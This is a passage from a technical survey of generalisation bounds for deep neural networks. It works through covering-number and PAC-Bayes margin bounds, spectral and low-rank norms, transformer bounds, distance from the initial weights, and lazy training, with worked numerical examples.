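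Maurey's lemma, which Bartlett had used for single hidden layers in the 1990s, now applies to the whole matrix. Draw m simple matrices at random, with probabilities proportional to their absolute weights, and average them with the right signs and scale. The average equals WX in expectation, and the expected squared error is at most b²‖X‖_F²/m. Some draw must do at least as well as the expectation, so m = b²‖X‖_F²/ε² terms suffice, up to rounding. There are at most 2H² signed simple matrices to draw from, hence at most (2H²)^m averages, and

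ln N ≤ (b²‖X‖_F²/ε²) · ln(2H²).

The bound uses the (2,1)-norm so that width appears only inside the logarithm. The same argument with the Frobenius norm of W gives an extra factor of the dimension.

The cover for the whole network grows one layer at a time. For every approximate output X̂_{j−1} of layer j − 1, build a cover of what layer j can do to it, with accuracy ε_j. If X_j is the true output of layer j, then

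‖X_j − X̂_j‖_F ≤ ρ_j ‖W_j‖₂ ‖X_{j−1} − X̂_{j−1}‖_F + ρ_j ε_j.

Each layer multiplies the existing error by at most its Lipschitz constant and adds an error of its own. By the last layer, the error from layer j has been multiplied by at most the product of the spectral norms of all later layers. The inputs to layer j can be as large as ‖X‖_F times the product of the spectral norms of all earlier layers. Together, these two factors give the full product of spectral norms.

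The last step is to divide the total error ε among the layers. Suppose layer j may contribute a share α_j, with the shares summing to 1, and write c_j for its ratio ‖W_j − M_j‖_{2,1}/‖W_j‖₂. The logarithms of the cover sizes add, and their sum is proportional to Σ_j c_j²/α_j². The sum is smallest when α_j is proportional to c_j^(2/3), which makes it proportional to (Σ_j c_j^(2/3))³. The square root of this expression, (Σ_j c_j^(2/3))^(3/2), is the correction term in Λ, so the exponents 2/3 and 3/2 come from dividing the error optimally.

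The reference matrices do not enlarge the cover, because once X̂_{j−1} is fixed, M_j X̂_{j−1} is a known matrix and only (W_j − M_j)X̂_{j−1} needs covering. In Dudley's integral, √(ln N) is proportional to 1/ε, so integrating adds only a factor of ln n. A grid over norms and margins, like the grid of radii for linear predictors, then extends the result to all weights. The number of classes K enters only through logarithms because the cover approximates all the class scores together, whereas earlier proofs handled each score separately and incurred a factor of √K.

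Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of this class of functions that grows with the product of spectral norms, though not with the correction term, so some dependence on the product is unavoidable. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, argue that lower bounds of this type reflect the scale of the outputs more than the richness of the class, and that they do not settle what happens when the spectral norms are of order 1 or the loss is bounded. Classification losses are bounded, so better bounds may still be possible for them, and several of the bounds from 2025 and 2026 take advantage of this.

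### How much noise the margin can absorb

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) give a second proof of nearly the same bound, using PAC-Bayes theory, in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. Their proof considers how much random noise one can add to the weights before the network loses its margin.

Their first lemma turns a statement about noisy networks into one about the trained network itself. Suppose that noise u, with probability at least 1/2, changes every score by less than γ/4 on every input of norm at most R. Then

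error rate ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + 4 √( (KL(w+u‖P) + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

Such noise changes the gap between two scores by less than γ/2. If the trained network misclassifies a new input, the noisy network's margin on that input is below γ/2. If the noisy network's margin on a training example is below γ/2, the trained network's margin is below γ. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds how often the noisy network's margin falls below γ/2 on new inputs, using how often it does so on training examples. It therefore also bounds the trained network's error on new inputs, using how often its training margins fall below γ. Discarding the noise that changes the scores too much at most doubles the divergence, apart from a constant.

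The second lemma limits the damage. If the noise U_j in each layer satisfies ‖U_j‖₂ ≤ ‖W_j‖₂/L, then for ReLU networks

‖f_{w+u}(x) − f_w(x)‖ ≤ e · R · ( ∏_i ‖W_i‖₂ ) · Σ_j ‖U_j‖₂/‖W_j‖₂.

The argument is the layer recursion from the covering proof, with noise in place of approximation error. Each noisy layer magnifies earlier errors by at most (1 + 1/L)‖W_i‖₂, and over L layers the factors of (1 + 1/L) multiply to at most e.

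Rescaling a ReLU network can give all its layers the same spectral norm β without changing the function. Let every weight receive independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With probability at least 1/2, the noise matrices in all layers have spectral norm at most σ√(2H ln(4LH)), so the margin survives if

σ = γ / ( 42 · L · R · β^(L−1) · √(H ln(4LH)) ).

With a Gaussian prior centred at zero, the divergence is Σ_j ‖W_j‖_F²/(2σ²). Substituting σ gives a complexity term of order

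√( R² L² H ln(LH) · ∏_j ‖W_j‖₂² · Σ_j ( ‖W_j‖_F²/‖W_j‖₂² ) / (γ²n) ).

The prior must not depend on the trained weights, but σ depends on them through β. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore repeat the argument for a grid of about L·n^(1/(2L)) values of β, which adds only a logarithmic term to the bound.

Halving every entry of the earlier random 1024 by 1024 matrix gives it a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 16. For ten such layers with R = γ = 1, the lemma permits a noise level σ of only about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, while a typical weight is nearly 700 times larger. The divergence is about 2.5 × 10¹², and the bound falls below 1 only with about 4 × 10¹³ examples. Much of this looseness comes from the lemma's assumption that the error at every layer points in the direction that later layers magnify most. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that a numerical evaluation by Dziugaite and Roy in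 2017 gave non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds, far tighter than those from either spectral formula.

### Width and depth on equal layers

The ten-layer example also allows a direct comparison of the bounds. Suppose each of the L layers is an H by H matrix with spectral norm 1, Frobenius norm F and (2,1)-norm b. Let R = γ = 1, and set all reference matrices to zero. In the example, F = 16 and each row has length about 1/2, so b is about 512. The table gives the leading factor of each bound and the sample size n at which that factor divided by √n falls to 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

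| Bound | Leading factor | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Peeling with Frobenius norms | √L · F^L | about 10²⁵ |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | L^(3/2) · √H · F | 2.6 × 10⁸ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | L^(3/2) · b | 2.6 × 10⁸ |
| Counting weights | L · H | 1.0 × 10⁸ |

Both spectral bounds depend on depth through a factor of L^(3/2) and through the product of spectral norms, which is 1 here. Width enters the PAC-Bayes bound explicitly, through the spectral norm of the noise, and the covering bound implicitly, through b, the sum of H row lengths. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, b ≤ √H·F, with equality when all rows are equally long, as they nearly are in a random matrix. If only one unit in a layer had non-zero incoming weights, b would equal F, and the covering bound would be smaller by a factor of √H, or 32.

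So the covering bound is never worse than the PAC-Bayes bound, up to constants and logarithms, as Neyshabur and colleagues concede. (Their bound did beat the one in the first preprint of the covering result on dense weights, because that version used the sum of absolute entries instead of the (2,1)-norm.) But the constants and logarithms are not small. With those in the two papers, the covering bound falls below 1 in this example only at about 10¹⁷ training examples, roughly three thousand times as many as the PAC-Bayes bound requires.

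In the last row of the table, the product of spectral norms is 1 and the margin is close to the largest possible, yet a bound based on counting the weights is still tighter. Neyshabur and colleagues calculate that their bound is tighter only when F² is smaller than H/L, which at spectral norm 1 means a stable rank below H/L. The random matrix has a stable rank of about H/4, so it fails this condition in any network deeper than four layers. Norm bounds of this kind can improve on counting weights only if training leaves structure in the weights, such as a few dominant directions.

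### Normalised margins

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains why a bound that uses the margin without the spectral norms, of order RL√H/(γ√n), would be invalid. Multiplying the top layer of a ReLU network by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes every margin 100 times larger, so γ can be raised by the same factor without increasing the training error. Repeating this would drive the bound to zero, even though the network's true error has not changed. In the spectral bounds, the product of norms also grows by a factor of 100, so its ratio to γ stays the same.

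The same problem arises in ordinary training, without deliberate rescaling. Bartlett and colleagues observed in 2017 that their networks' weights kept growing after the gap between training and test error had levelled off. They therefore studied normalised margins, meaning each example's margin divided by Λ‖X‖_F/n, the quantity that multiplies 1/γ in their theorem.

They trained AlexNet by stochastic gradient descent with step size 0.01 and no regularisation. On CIFAR10, the raw margins at the end of training looked similar for true and random labels. After normalisation, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels, as they must be for the bound to separate the two runs. During training the product of spectral norms kept rising, but the product divided by the margin fell, and the distribution of normalised margins stabilised. The Euclidean norm of the weights did not track the generalisation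 gap in this way.

Normalised margins ranked the datasets in a mostly sensible order. MNIST, on which many methods reach about 1% test error, had much larger margins than CIFAR10, and MNIST with random labels had slightly smaller ones than CIFAR10 with random labels. By this measure, CIFAR100, which sorts the same kind of images into 100 classes, was about as hard as CIFAR10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues point to the network's large test error on CIFAR100, but a network can learn to predict CIFAR100 labels better than chance and cannot do so for random ones, so the measure misses a real difference. Adding weight decay did not visibly change the margins.

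Most of these results are plotted distributions, and the numbers in the text concern noise in the images. Uniform noise of scale 0.15 flipped the predicted label on 5.86% of the 100 lowest-margin images and on 0.04% of high-margin images. This supports treating the margin as a measure of stability, but it is not evidence about the generalisation gap. The plots use the sum of absolute entries in Λ, although Bartlett and colleagues report negligible differences with the (2,1)-norm or the Frobenius norm.

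These results come from one architecture and a handful of datasets, but researchers have since tested spectral measures on many more networks. The theorem also takes large normalised margins as given, and Bartlett and colleagues left open why stochastic gradient descent should find them.

### Low rank and sparse weights

Work since 2025 has concentrated on the structure that the comparison with counting calls for. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* replaces the Frobenius and (2,1)-norms with a soft count of a matrix's important directions. If s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … are the singular values of W_j, let

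q_j = Σ_i (s_i/s_1)^p, for some p between 0 and 2.

At p = 2 this is the stable rank. As p falls to 0 it approaches the ordinary rank, the number of non-zero singular values. With Π for the product of spectral norms, equal widths, 1-Lipschitz activations and reference matrices at zero, the main term of the bound is of order

(L/γ)^(p/(p+2)) · √( (L/n) · Σ_j (RΠ)^(2p/(p+2)) · q_j^(2/(p+2)) · H^((2p+2)/(p+2)) ).

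The proof splits each weight matrix into two parts by applying a threshold to its singular values. Only a few singular values can lie above the threshold, so the first part has low rank, and counting its parameters gives a small cover. The second part has a small Frobenius norm, so a norm-based argument can cover it. The best threshold balances the sizes of the two covers. The bound holds for all values of p at once, so p may differ between layers and depend on the trained weights.

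At p = 0, the number of examples needed depends on the product of spectral norms only logarithmically. A network whose matrices have rank r needs about L²Hr examples, compared with L²H² from counting every weight. The general theorem also has a term of order L³, but a separate argument removes it at p = 0. With ten layers of width 1024 and rank 10, L²Hr is about 10⁶. If the ten singular values of each layer all equal 1, the 2017 PAC-Bayes formula gives about 10⁷ examples when RΠ/γ is 1. If that ratio were 2¹⁰, the 2017 requirement would rise about a millionfold, while the new one would rise only logarithmically.

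Weight decay gives a reason to expect such matrices in trained networks, though whether they occur is an empirical question. For a deep network without activations, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a given overall matrix is L·Σ_i s_i^(2/L), where the s_i are its singular values. As the depth L grows, all non-zero singular values contribute almost equally, whatever their size, so the penalty approaches a penalty on rank. For networks with activations, most of the evidence concerns low-rank layer outputs, whereas the bound needs low-rank weights. The best reference matrix for the bound is usually zero, since q_j then measures the rank of the trained layer.

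A variant of the theorem replaces the product of R and the spectral norms of all layers before layer j with the largest activation norm entering layer j on the training set, which is usually much smaller. According to the paper, its bounds are still vacuous for large networks unless one optimises them aggressively.

Nong and Ledent apply the same cut to individual weights instead of singular values. Each layer splits into a few large entries, which they count, and many small ones, which they cover by norm. In the limit the bound is of order

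√( (L/n) · number of non-zero weights ).

If 99% of the weights are exactly zero, the number of examples needed is 1% of what a count of all the weights would require. An earlier peeling bound for sparse convolutional networks contained a factor k^L, where k is the largest number of active connections into any unit. The new bound avoids this factor. Nong and Ledent report that in heavily overparametrised networks their bound depends less on the initial choice of architecture than comparable bounds do. The two theorems complement each other because a low-rank matrix can have no zero entries, while a sparse matrix such as the identity can have full rank.

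### Trained transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, add a step called attention, in which each position in a text receives a weighted average of information from the others. Norm bounds for transformers by Edelman and colleagues in 2022 and by Trauger and Tewari in 2024 have a leading factor (norm limit) · C^L · L^(3/2), where L is the number of layers and C is the worst-case growth of an error in one layer. The norm limits use the (2,1)-norm and the sum of absolute entries, and must be set before training.

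Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, carry the singular-value cut over to this setting. If all matrices are H by H and share one value of p, their leading factor is

( Σ_i s_i^p )^(1/(p+2)) · C^(Lp/(p+2)) · L^((2p+2)/(p+2)) · H^((p+1)/(p+2)).

The full theorem allows a different p for each layer and for each of the query-key, value and feedforward matrices, all chosen after training. This helps because attention matrices often have more low-rank structure than feedforward ones. With twelve layers and C = 2, the factor C^L in the older bounds is 4,096. The new bound reduces it to 64 at p = 2 and to 1 at p = 0, but depends explicitly on width, whereas the older bounds depend on width implicitly through their norm limits.

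The theorem assumes spectral norms below limits fixed in advance, a Lipschitz activation that maps zero to zero, and a simplified block with a single attention head that rescales any row longer than 1. The bound grows logarithmically with the length of the text, which Trauger and Tewari's does not. Sakai and Imaizumi computed leading factors, adapted to the BERT architecture, on BERT Miniatures, a family of small trained language models of varying depth and width. Their factor grew substantially more slowly with depth and width than the one from Edelman and colleagues. This compares only the growth rates of two formulas, so the bound could still be vacuous.

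### Noise shaped to the network

The PAC-Bayes proof of 2017 adds equal noise to every weight, although some weights affect the output far more than others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the noise have any covariance matrix and choose the one that minimises an upper bound on the divergence. Their starting point is a sensitivity matrix A that satisfies

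largest change in any score ≤ ‖Au‖

for noise u. The covariance they obtain is proportional to (I + cAᵀA)⁻¹, with c = 16κ‖w‖²/γ² and κ about 4. It puts less noise in directions to which the scores are sensitive and more where they barely react. Working with the length of Au also replaces the spectral norm of the noise matrices, which had introduced a factor of ln(LH).

The gain depends entirely on A. In the 2017 bound, the part under the square root contains L²H ln(LH). A diagonal A, which is valid for any ReLU network, gives L²H², which is about 110 times larger for ten layers of width 1024. A low-rank A gives L²K, where K is the number of classes, on the grounds that noise can affect the K scores only through a K-dimensional set of directions in each layer. With K = 10, this would make the required sample about 950 times smaller than under the 2017 bound, ignoring constants. Other choices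 of A for convolutional networks replace the norms of full weight matrices with those of the much smaller filters.

The low-rank result needs more caution than the diagonal one. Its proof approximates the change in the scores by a first-order Taylor expansion and drops the remainder. The sensitive directions also vary between inputs, whereas the margin lemma requires a single noise distribution for all inputs. Until a proof controls both effects, replacing H by K is better read as a heuristic than a guarantee.

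## Distance from the initial weights

When a bound uses the distance of the weights from zero, most of that distance comes from the random initialisation, which contains no information about the data. In the earlier example, the 1024 by 1024 matrix had a Frobenius norm of 32 before training, and an update of norm 1 increased it by only 0.02.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, built an argument on this. Take a network that nobody has trained. Its weights do not depend on the sample, so its generalisation gap is only about 1/√n, whatever the width. Now compute the product of its squared Frobenius norms. Under Xavier initialisation, a standard scheme, the weights of a deep network have variance of order 1/H. Each of the L − 2 matrices between hidden layers has H² entries, so its squared norm is of order H. The squared norms of the first and last matrices do not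 grow with width. Hence

∏_j ‖W_j⁰‖_F² grows like H^(L−2).

With five layers, quadrupling the width multiplies this product by 64. The peeling bound, which uses the unsquared norms, grows by a factor of 8, while the true gap does not change.

Although an untrained network predicts no better than chance, the example is still relevant if training moves the weights only a short way, because the trained network then has nearly the same product. Nagarajan and Kolter add that random starting points lie farther from the origin, and from each other, as width grows. Two independent draws of the 1024 by 1024 matrix are about 45 apart. There is little reason to expect gradient descent to move the weights from either draw to near zero.

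They therefore define a network's capacity relative to one particular draw of the initial weights, as the set of weights that training reaches from there on most samples. Distance from initialisation is the simplest description of that set. It also limits the spectral norms, because

‖W_j‖₂ ≤ ‖W_j⁰‖₂ + ‖W_j − W_j⁰‖_F,

and the first term on the right stays near 2 at any width in the example. If the distance does not grow with width, neither does the product of spectral norms. The converse fails, since a second random draw also has spectral norm 2 but is 45 away.

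Distance from the initial weights has its own defect, because it depends on more than the function the network computes. Shuffling the 1,024 hidden units of a layer, along with their weights, leaves that function unchanged but moves the weight matrix by about 45.

### Width comes back through the noise

A PAC-Bayes bound depends on where the prior is centred. For two Gaussians with the same variance σ², the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². With σ = 0.01, the 1024 by 1024 matrix and an update of norm 1, a prior centred at the initial weights gives a divergence of 1/0.0002 = 5,000, while one centred at zero gives 1025/0.0002, or about 5 million. With 50,000 examples, the square-root term in the bound is 0.22 for the first prior and about 7 for the second.

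Both figures assume that the network tolerates noise of size 0.01 on every weight, but whether it does depends on the width. A Gaussian noise matrix has a spectral norm of about 2σ√H, which is 0.64 here. At four times the width it is 1.28, while the spectral norm of the initial matrix is still 2. To keep the spectral norm of the noise fixed, σ has to shrink in proportion to 1/√H.

The PAC-Bayes proof of 2017 made this exact: with probability at least 1/2, the noise in every layer has spectral norm at most σ√(2H ln(4LH)). *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) sets this limit equal to a tolerance τ and centres the prior at the initial weights. Suppose that, for every network within Frobenius distance B of the start, noise of spectral norm τ in each layer changes the scores by less than γ/4. The divergence is then at most

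B² · H ln(4LH) / τ².

For ten layers with B = τ = 1, this is about 11,000 at width 1024 and 49,000 at width 4096. With the margin lemma's constants, the bound falls below 1 at about 174,000 examples for width 1024 and 787,000 for width 4096, although the weights of both networks have moved equally far.

Measuring from the initial weights still helps. If the weights are measured from zero, their squared norm contributes another factor of H, so the divergence grows like H² instead of H. The bound uses the square root of the divergence, so measuring from the initial weights reduces that term by a factor of √H. Nagarajan and Kolter also find that using the distance tightens the 2017 PAC-Bayes bound by √H, but that the bound still depends on width.

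### Optimising the bound itself

The calculation above gives every weight the same noise. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, let each weight have its own, and chose the amounts by minimising the bound. Their prior is a Gaussian with variance λ centred at the random initial weights w₀. The second distribution Q has mean w and variance sᵢ for weight i. The divergence is

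KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ ‖w − w₀‖²/λ + Σᵢ ( sᵢ/λ − 1 − ln(sᵢ/λ) ) ].

A weight that the network doesn't need can keep the prior's variance and return to its initial value, adding nothing to the divergence. For a weight that must be precise, the divergence grows only logarithmically as the variance shrinks. If the variance has to be 100 times smaller than the prior's, the sum grows by 3.6 and the divergence by 1.8. If all weights had equal noise, a few sensitive ones would require a small σ for the rest too, which would increase the distance term.

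Dziugaite and Roy first trained fully connected ReLU networks by stochastic gradient descent on 55,000 MNIST images, with the digits grouped into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Starting from the trained weights, they ran 200,000 more steps to adjust w, the sᵢ and λ to minimise a smooth upper bound on the PAC-Bayes bound. They then rounded λ to a grid fixed in advance, used a union bound to account for that choice, and evaluated the PAC-Bayes bound itself.

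The last step used a sharper form of the theorem than the square-root version. It bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips whose probabilities of heads are the training error and the expected error. The improvement over the square-root form is largest when the training error is small. For the network in the first row below, the sharper form gives 0.161, while the square-root form would give about 0.245.

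| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error after ordinary training | Test error of Q | Divergence | Bound on the error of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| One of 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 0.179 |
| Two of 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 0.186 |
| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| One of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 1.352 |

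As far as Dziugaite and Roy knew, these were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples. On true labels, the bounds are loose, at five to six times the error of Q, but they still guarantee that the networks have learned something. On random labels, the divergence is 39 times larger and the bound is vacuous.

Doubling the width raised the divergence by 16% with one hidden layer and by 31% with two. If every weight had the same noise and the distance were unchanged, the divergence would have more than doubled. This suggests that most of the width penalty comes from using equal noise, although the optimisation also moved w, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise.

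The guarantee covers the randomised network Q, not the network that ordinary training produced. The two are close on true labels, because the originally trained weights lie nearer the centre of Q than a typical draw from Q does. On random labels, the optimisation moved the weights considerably.

Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior at w₀ because of the reordering problem described above. A prior at zero gives every ordering of the hidden units the same probability. Spreading Q over all the orderings too could lower the divergence by at most the logarithm of their number. For 600 units that is ln(600!), or about 3,240, which is large compared with 5,144, but they saw no practical way to compute it. Random initialisation picks out one ordering, and if training keeps to it, a prior at w₀ lowers the divergence without the need to spread Q. They report much better bounds with the prior centred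 at w₀ than at zero.

They also evaluated a path-norm bound, measured from zero, on a network with 600 hidden units. At the usual initial scale, the bound was vacuous before training started. With initial weights 400 times smaller, it became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data. A penalty strong enough to keep the bound below 1 left the training error at 20% or more. This comparison changes the norm and the type of bound as well as the point from which distance is measured, so it cannot isolate the effect of that point.

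More recently, Lei and Xie isolated the effect of measuring weights from initialisation instead of from zero. They trained two-layer ReLU networks to separate the digits 1 and 7, at widths from 64 to 262,144, and computed the same path norm with the hidden weights measured each way. The norm was substantially smaller when they measured from initialisation. They compared the two only for the hidden layer, because the top layer's norm and its distance from initialisation are close. Their theorem, one of the guarantees for balls around the initial weights, uses these distances to give bounds below 1 for ordinary networks without added noise.

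### How far training moves the weights

None of this would help if wider networks moved farther from their initial weights. Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether they do in a 2017 workshop version of their paper, using networks with four hidden layers trained on MNIST and CIFAR10. They measured the Frobenius distance over all weights and biases together. In the main experiment, they trained on MNIST until at least 99% of the examples had a margin of 10 or more, so that networks of different widths stopped at a comparable point.

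The distance stayed flat or fell as width increased. In some runs it rose slightly at very large widths, roughly with the logarithm of H. The pattern held on both datasets and with both squared-error and cross-entropy loss.

The more labels Nagarajan and Kolter randomised, the farther the weights moved from initialisation, and the increase was steeper for larger training sets. Distance therefore separates training on true labels from training on random ones, the two cases that Zhang and colleagues had contrasted using the same architecture. In the main experiment, networks with noisy labels had to reach a margin of 10 on 99% of the training examples, just as those with clean labels did, so the extra distance is what it took to memorise nearly all the noisy data. Distance also rose with noise in further experiments that used squared error and stopped training at about a tenth of the initial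 loss.

The distance also grew with the number of examples, n. On clean labels it grew as n^0.25 to n^0.4, so going from 1,000 to 50,000 examples multiplied it by between 2.7 and 4.8. This growth offsets part of the 1/√n factor in any bound that contains the distance. The distance grew faster in narrow networks and with noisy labels.

Nagarajan and Kolter left open why training should keep the distance independent of width, when nothing in the training loss penalises it.

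### What sets the distance in very wide networks

For two-layer networks of enormous width there is an answer. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study

f(x) = (1/√H) Σ_r a_r σ(⟨w_r, x⟩),

where σ is the ReLU, the signs a_r = ±1 are random and stay fixed, and gradient descent on the squared error trains only the vectors w_r. Inputs have length 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1. The initial weights are small enough that the network's first outputs are close to zero.

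Because of the factor 1/√H, each unit has only a small effect on the output, and each w_r needs to move only by an amount of order 1/√H. Each squared movement is then of order 1/H, so the sum over all H units is of order 1, and the Frobenius distance does not grow with H.

Small movements also make the distance computable. If no w_r moves much, almost every unit stays switched on or off for the same inputs as at the start, and the output is nearly linear in the displacement v of the weights. Let Z be the matrix whose i-th column is the gradient of f(xᵢ) at the initial weights. The outputs on the sample are then approximately Zᵀv, and gradient descent with step size η repeats

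v ← v − η Z(Zᵀv − y), starting from v = 0.

Every step is a combination of the columns of Z, so v always has the form Zc for some vector c. When training has fitted the labels, ZᵀZc = y. Write G for ZᵀZ, so that c = G⁻¹y and

‖v‖² = cᵀZᵀZc = yᵀG⁻¹y.

The distance from initialisation is therefore about √(yᵀG⁻¹y). As the width grows, G approaches a fixed matrix with entries

G_ij = ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ (π − arccos⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) / (2π).

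The network's kernel at initialisation is a table of similarities between pairs of inputs, computed from the untrained network. It depends only on the inputs, so one can find the distance from the initial weights without training the network.

For two training examples whose inputs are 10 degrees apart, G has 0.5 on the diagonal and about 0.465 off it, with eigenvalues 0.965 and 0.035. The distance is 1.4 if both labels are 1, and 7.6 if the labels are 1 and −1. The weights therefore move more than five times as far when these nearly identical inputs have opposite labels than when they have the same label.

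With n examples, yᵀG⁻¹y equals Σᵢ ⟨uᵢ, y⟩²/λᵢ, where the uᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G. Labels that line up with the large eigenvalues are cheap to fit. On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR, Arora and colleagues found that true labels do line up this way, while random labels spread almost evenly over all directions. The same eigenvalues govern speed, since the error along uᵢ shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλᵢ at each step. This explains why random labels take longer to fit. (Dziugaite and Roy trained for 20 passes through the data on true labels and needed 120 on random ones.)

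A linear-style complexity bound for weights near initialisation then limits the expected error, apart from a smaller logarithmic term, to

√(2 yᵀG⁻¹y / n).

The bound does not depend on width. If the labels follow a linear function ⟨β, x⟩ with ‖β‖ = 1, the distance is at most 3 for any number of examples, and for the square of that function it is at most 6. The bound then shrinks like 1/√n. For random ±1 labels, the average of yᵀG⁻¹y is Σᵢ 1/λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of G. These eigenvalues sum to n/2, so the average is at least 2n, and the bound is typically about 2 or more at every sample size. In the experiments, the bound rose with the share of random labels and almost matched the trend of the test error.

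Distance thus grows at least as fast as √n for random labels and not at all for the simplest targets. The rates that Nagarajan and Kolter measured lie in between, which is plausible for real images, but their networks were deeper and far narrower than those the theory covers. The theorem on training speed, for instance, assumes a width of at least order n⁷, which is 10²¹ units for 1,000 examples.

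### The objection from lazy training

A network that behaves throughout training like its linear approximation at the initial weights can only reweight features fixed by its random initialisation. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* and argue that it does not explain the success of deep networks.

They show that laziness comes more from scale than from width. Suppose the output is α·h(w), with h(w₀) = 0. When α is large, the weights need to move only about 1/α to fit the labels. The linear part of h then contributes α · (1/α) = 1 to the output, and the curved part only α · (1/α²) = 1/α, so the model becomes linear in its weights as α grows. The factor 1/√H in the analysis by Arora and colleagues has the same effect, because it leaves the output far more sensitive to coordinated changes in the weights than a factor of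 1/H would.

Raising α can make the distance arbitrarily small, but in the experiments it made the networks perform worse, which is evidence against treating distance alone as a measure of complexity. Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR10 with α between 1 and 10⁷. As α increased, accuracy dropped markedly and then levelled off. Widened versions of VGG-11 and of a residual network reached 89.7% and 91.0% test accuracy under normal training, but only 61.7% and 56.7% in the lazy regime. A linear method on random features reached 84.2%.

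These lazy networks had training accuracies of 61.0% and 55.0%, slightly below their test accuracies, so their generalisation gap was about zero. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to fit the training data to very small eigenvalues in the linearised problem. They also cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%, so part of the shortfall comes from the architecture and the optimisation.

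Their synthetic experiment is better evidence that lazy training harms generalisation. They trained a two-layer network of 50 units on 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, labelled by a network of three units. The test loss rose with the scale of the initial weights and levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. In a two-dimensional version, both normal and lazy training brought the training loss close to zero, but only normal training found the directions of the labelling network's three units.

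Later work mostly accepts this division. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contrasts the lazy regime with a "rich" one, in which the kernel changes towards the target function. This change can greatly reduce the number of examples needed when the initial kernel suits the task poorly. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) objects that fixed-kernel theory "intentionally suppresses feature learning" and evaluates its own bounds at the trained weights, without assuming that they stayed near their initial values. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) partly disagrees, defining features that evolve during lazy training even though each individual weight converges to its initial value as width grows. This disagreement is about what counts as a feature and does not change the accuracy figures.

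The objection applies more to the explanation by Arora and colleagues than to distance itself. In their model, the spectral norm of the first layer grows like √H, so a fixed Frobenius distance becomes negligible beside it, but under the standard initialisation of deeper networks the spectral norm stays near 2. The rank-one update abᵀ from the earlier example has a tiny Frobenius norm compared with the initial matrix, but for inputs along b it changes the layer's output by as much as the output's length. A network can therefore stay close to its initial weights in Frobenius norm and still learn new features, if training concentrates the movement in a few directions.

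## What a ball around the initial weights can guarantee

If training moves the weights only a short distance, the trained weights lie in a small ball around the initial weights. Bounding the generalisation gap also requires that the networks in that ball compute a small class of functions. For a given radius, the size of that class depends on what the network does with the output of each weight matrix. In this section, B is the ball's radius in Frobenius norm, and the aim is a bound in terms of B that does not grow with the network's width.

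### Linear networks

Nagarajan and Kolter began with deep networks that have no activations. If the ball failed to control even these, there would be no hope for ReLU networks of the same shape. For a network with one output, whose weights and biases lie within total distance B of a Xavier initialisation, they proved a Rademacher complexity of order at most

L · c^L · (B + 1)^L · R/√n.

Here c is a constant, apart from logarithmic factors. Width does not otherwise appear.

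The proof works because, without activations, a matrix can come out of a sum: Σᵢ εᵢ W_j h(xᵢ) equals W_j Σᵢ εᵢ h(xᵢ). Each layer therefore multiplies the length of the random sum by at most its spectral norm, which cannot exceed ‖W_j⁰‖₂ + B inside the ball. After all L layers only ‖Σᵢ εᵢ xᵢ‖ remains, with mean at most R√n. (The biases account for the separate factor of L.)

This is the bound for linear predictors with a product of L spectral norms in place of the radius. It does not depend on the width, but it still grows exponentially with depth. For ten layers with initial spectral norm 2 and B = 1, the product is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Even at B = 0 the product is 1,024, although a ball of radius zero contains a single function and has complexity zero.

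A ReLU between the layers blocks the first step, because W_j can no longer be factored out of the sum. The peeling argument avoids this problem by factoring the norm of each row out of the activation. That doesn't help here, because the ball limits the change w_k − w_k⁰ in a row, and σ(⟨w_k, x⟩) does not scale with the change. Nagarajan and Kolter proved width-independent bounds on the outputs and gradients of ReLU networks in the ball, but left open whether the complexity has such a bound.

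### One small change that encodes every label

Magen and Shamir proved that bounding the distance from initialisation need not guarantee a sample size independent of dimension if the activation can be any Lipschitz function. They consider functions x ↦ f(Wx), where f is a fixed 1-Lipschitz function of the whole vector Wx and W lies within Frobenius distance 1 of a reference matrix W⁰. When W⁰ = 0, one finite sample size suffices in every dimension. When W⁰ is nonzero, there may be no such sample size, even if the spectral norm of W⁰ is very small.

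For any n, their proof constructs n inputs that the class can label in all 2ⁿ possible ways, with every score at least ε (say, 0.1) on the correct side of zero. In learning theory, the class is said to shatter these inputs.

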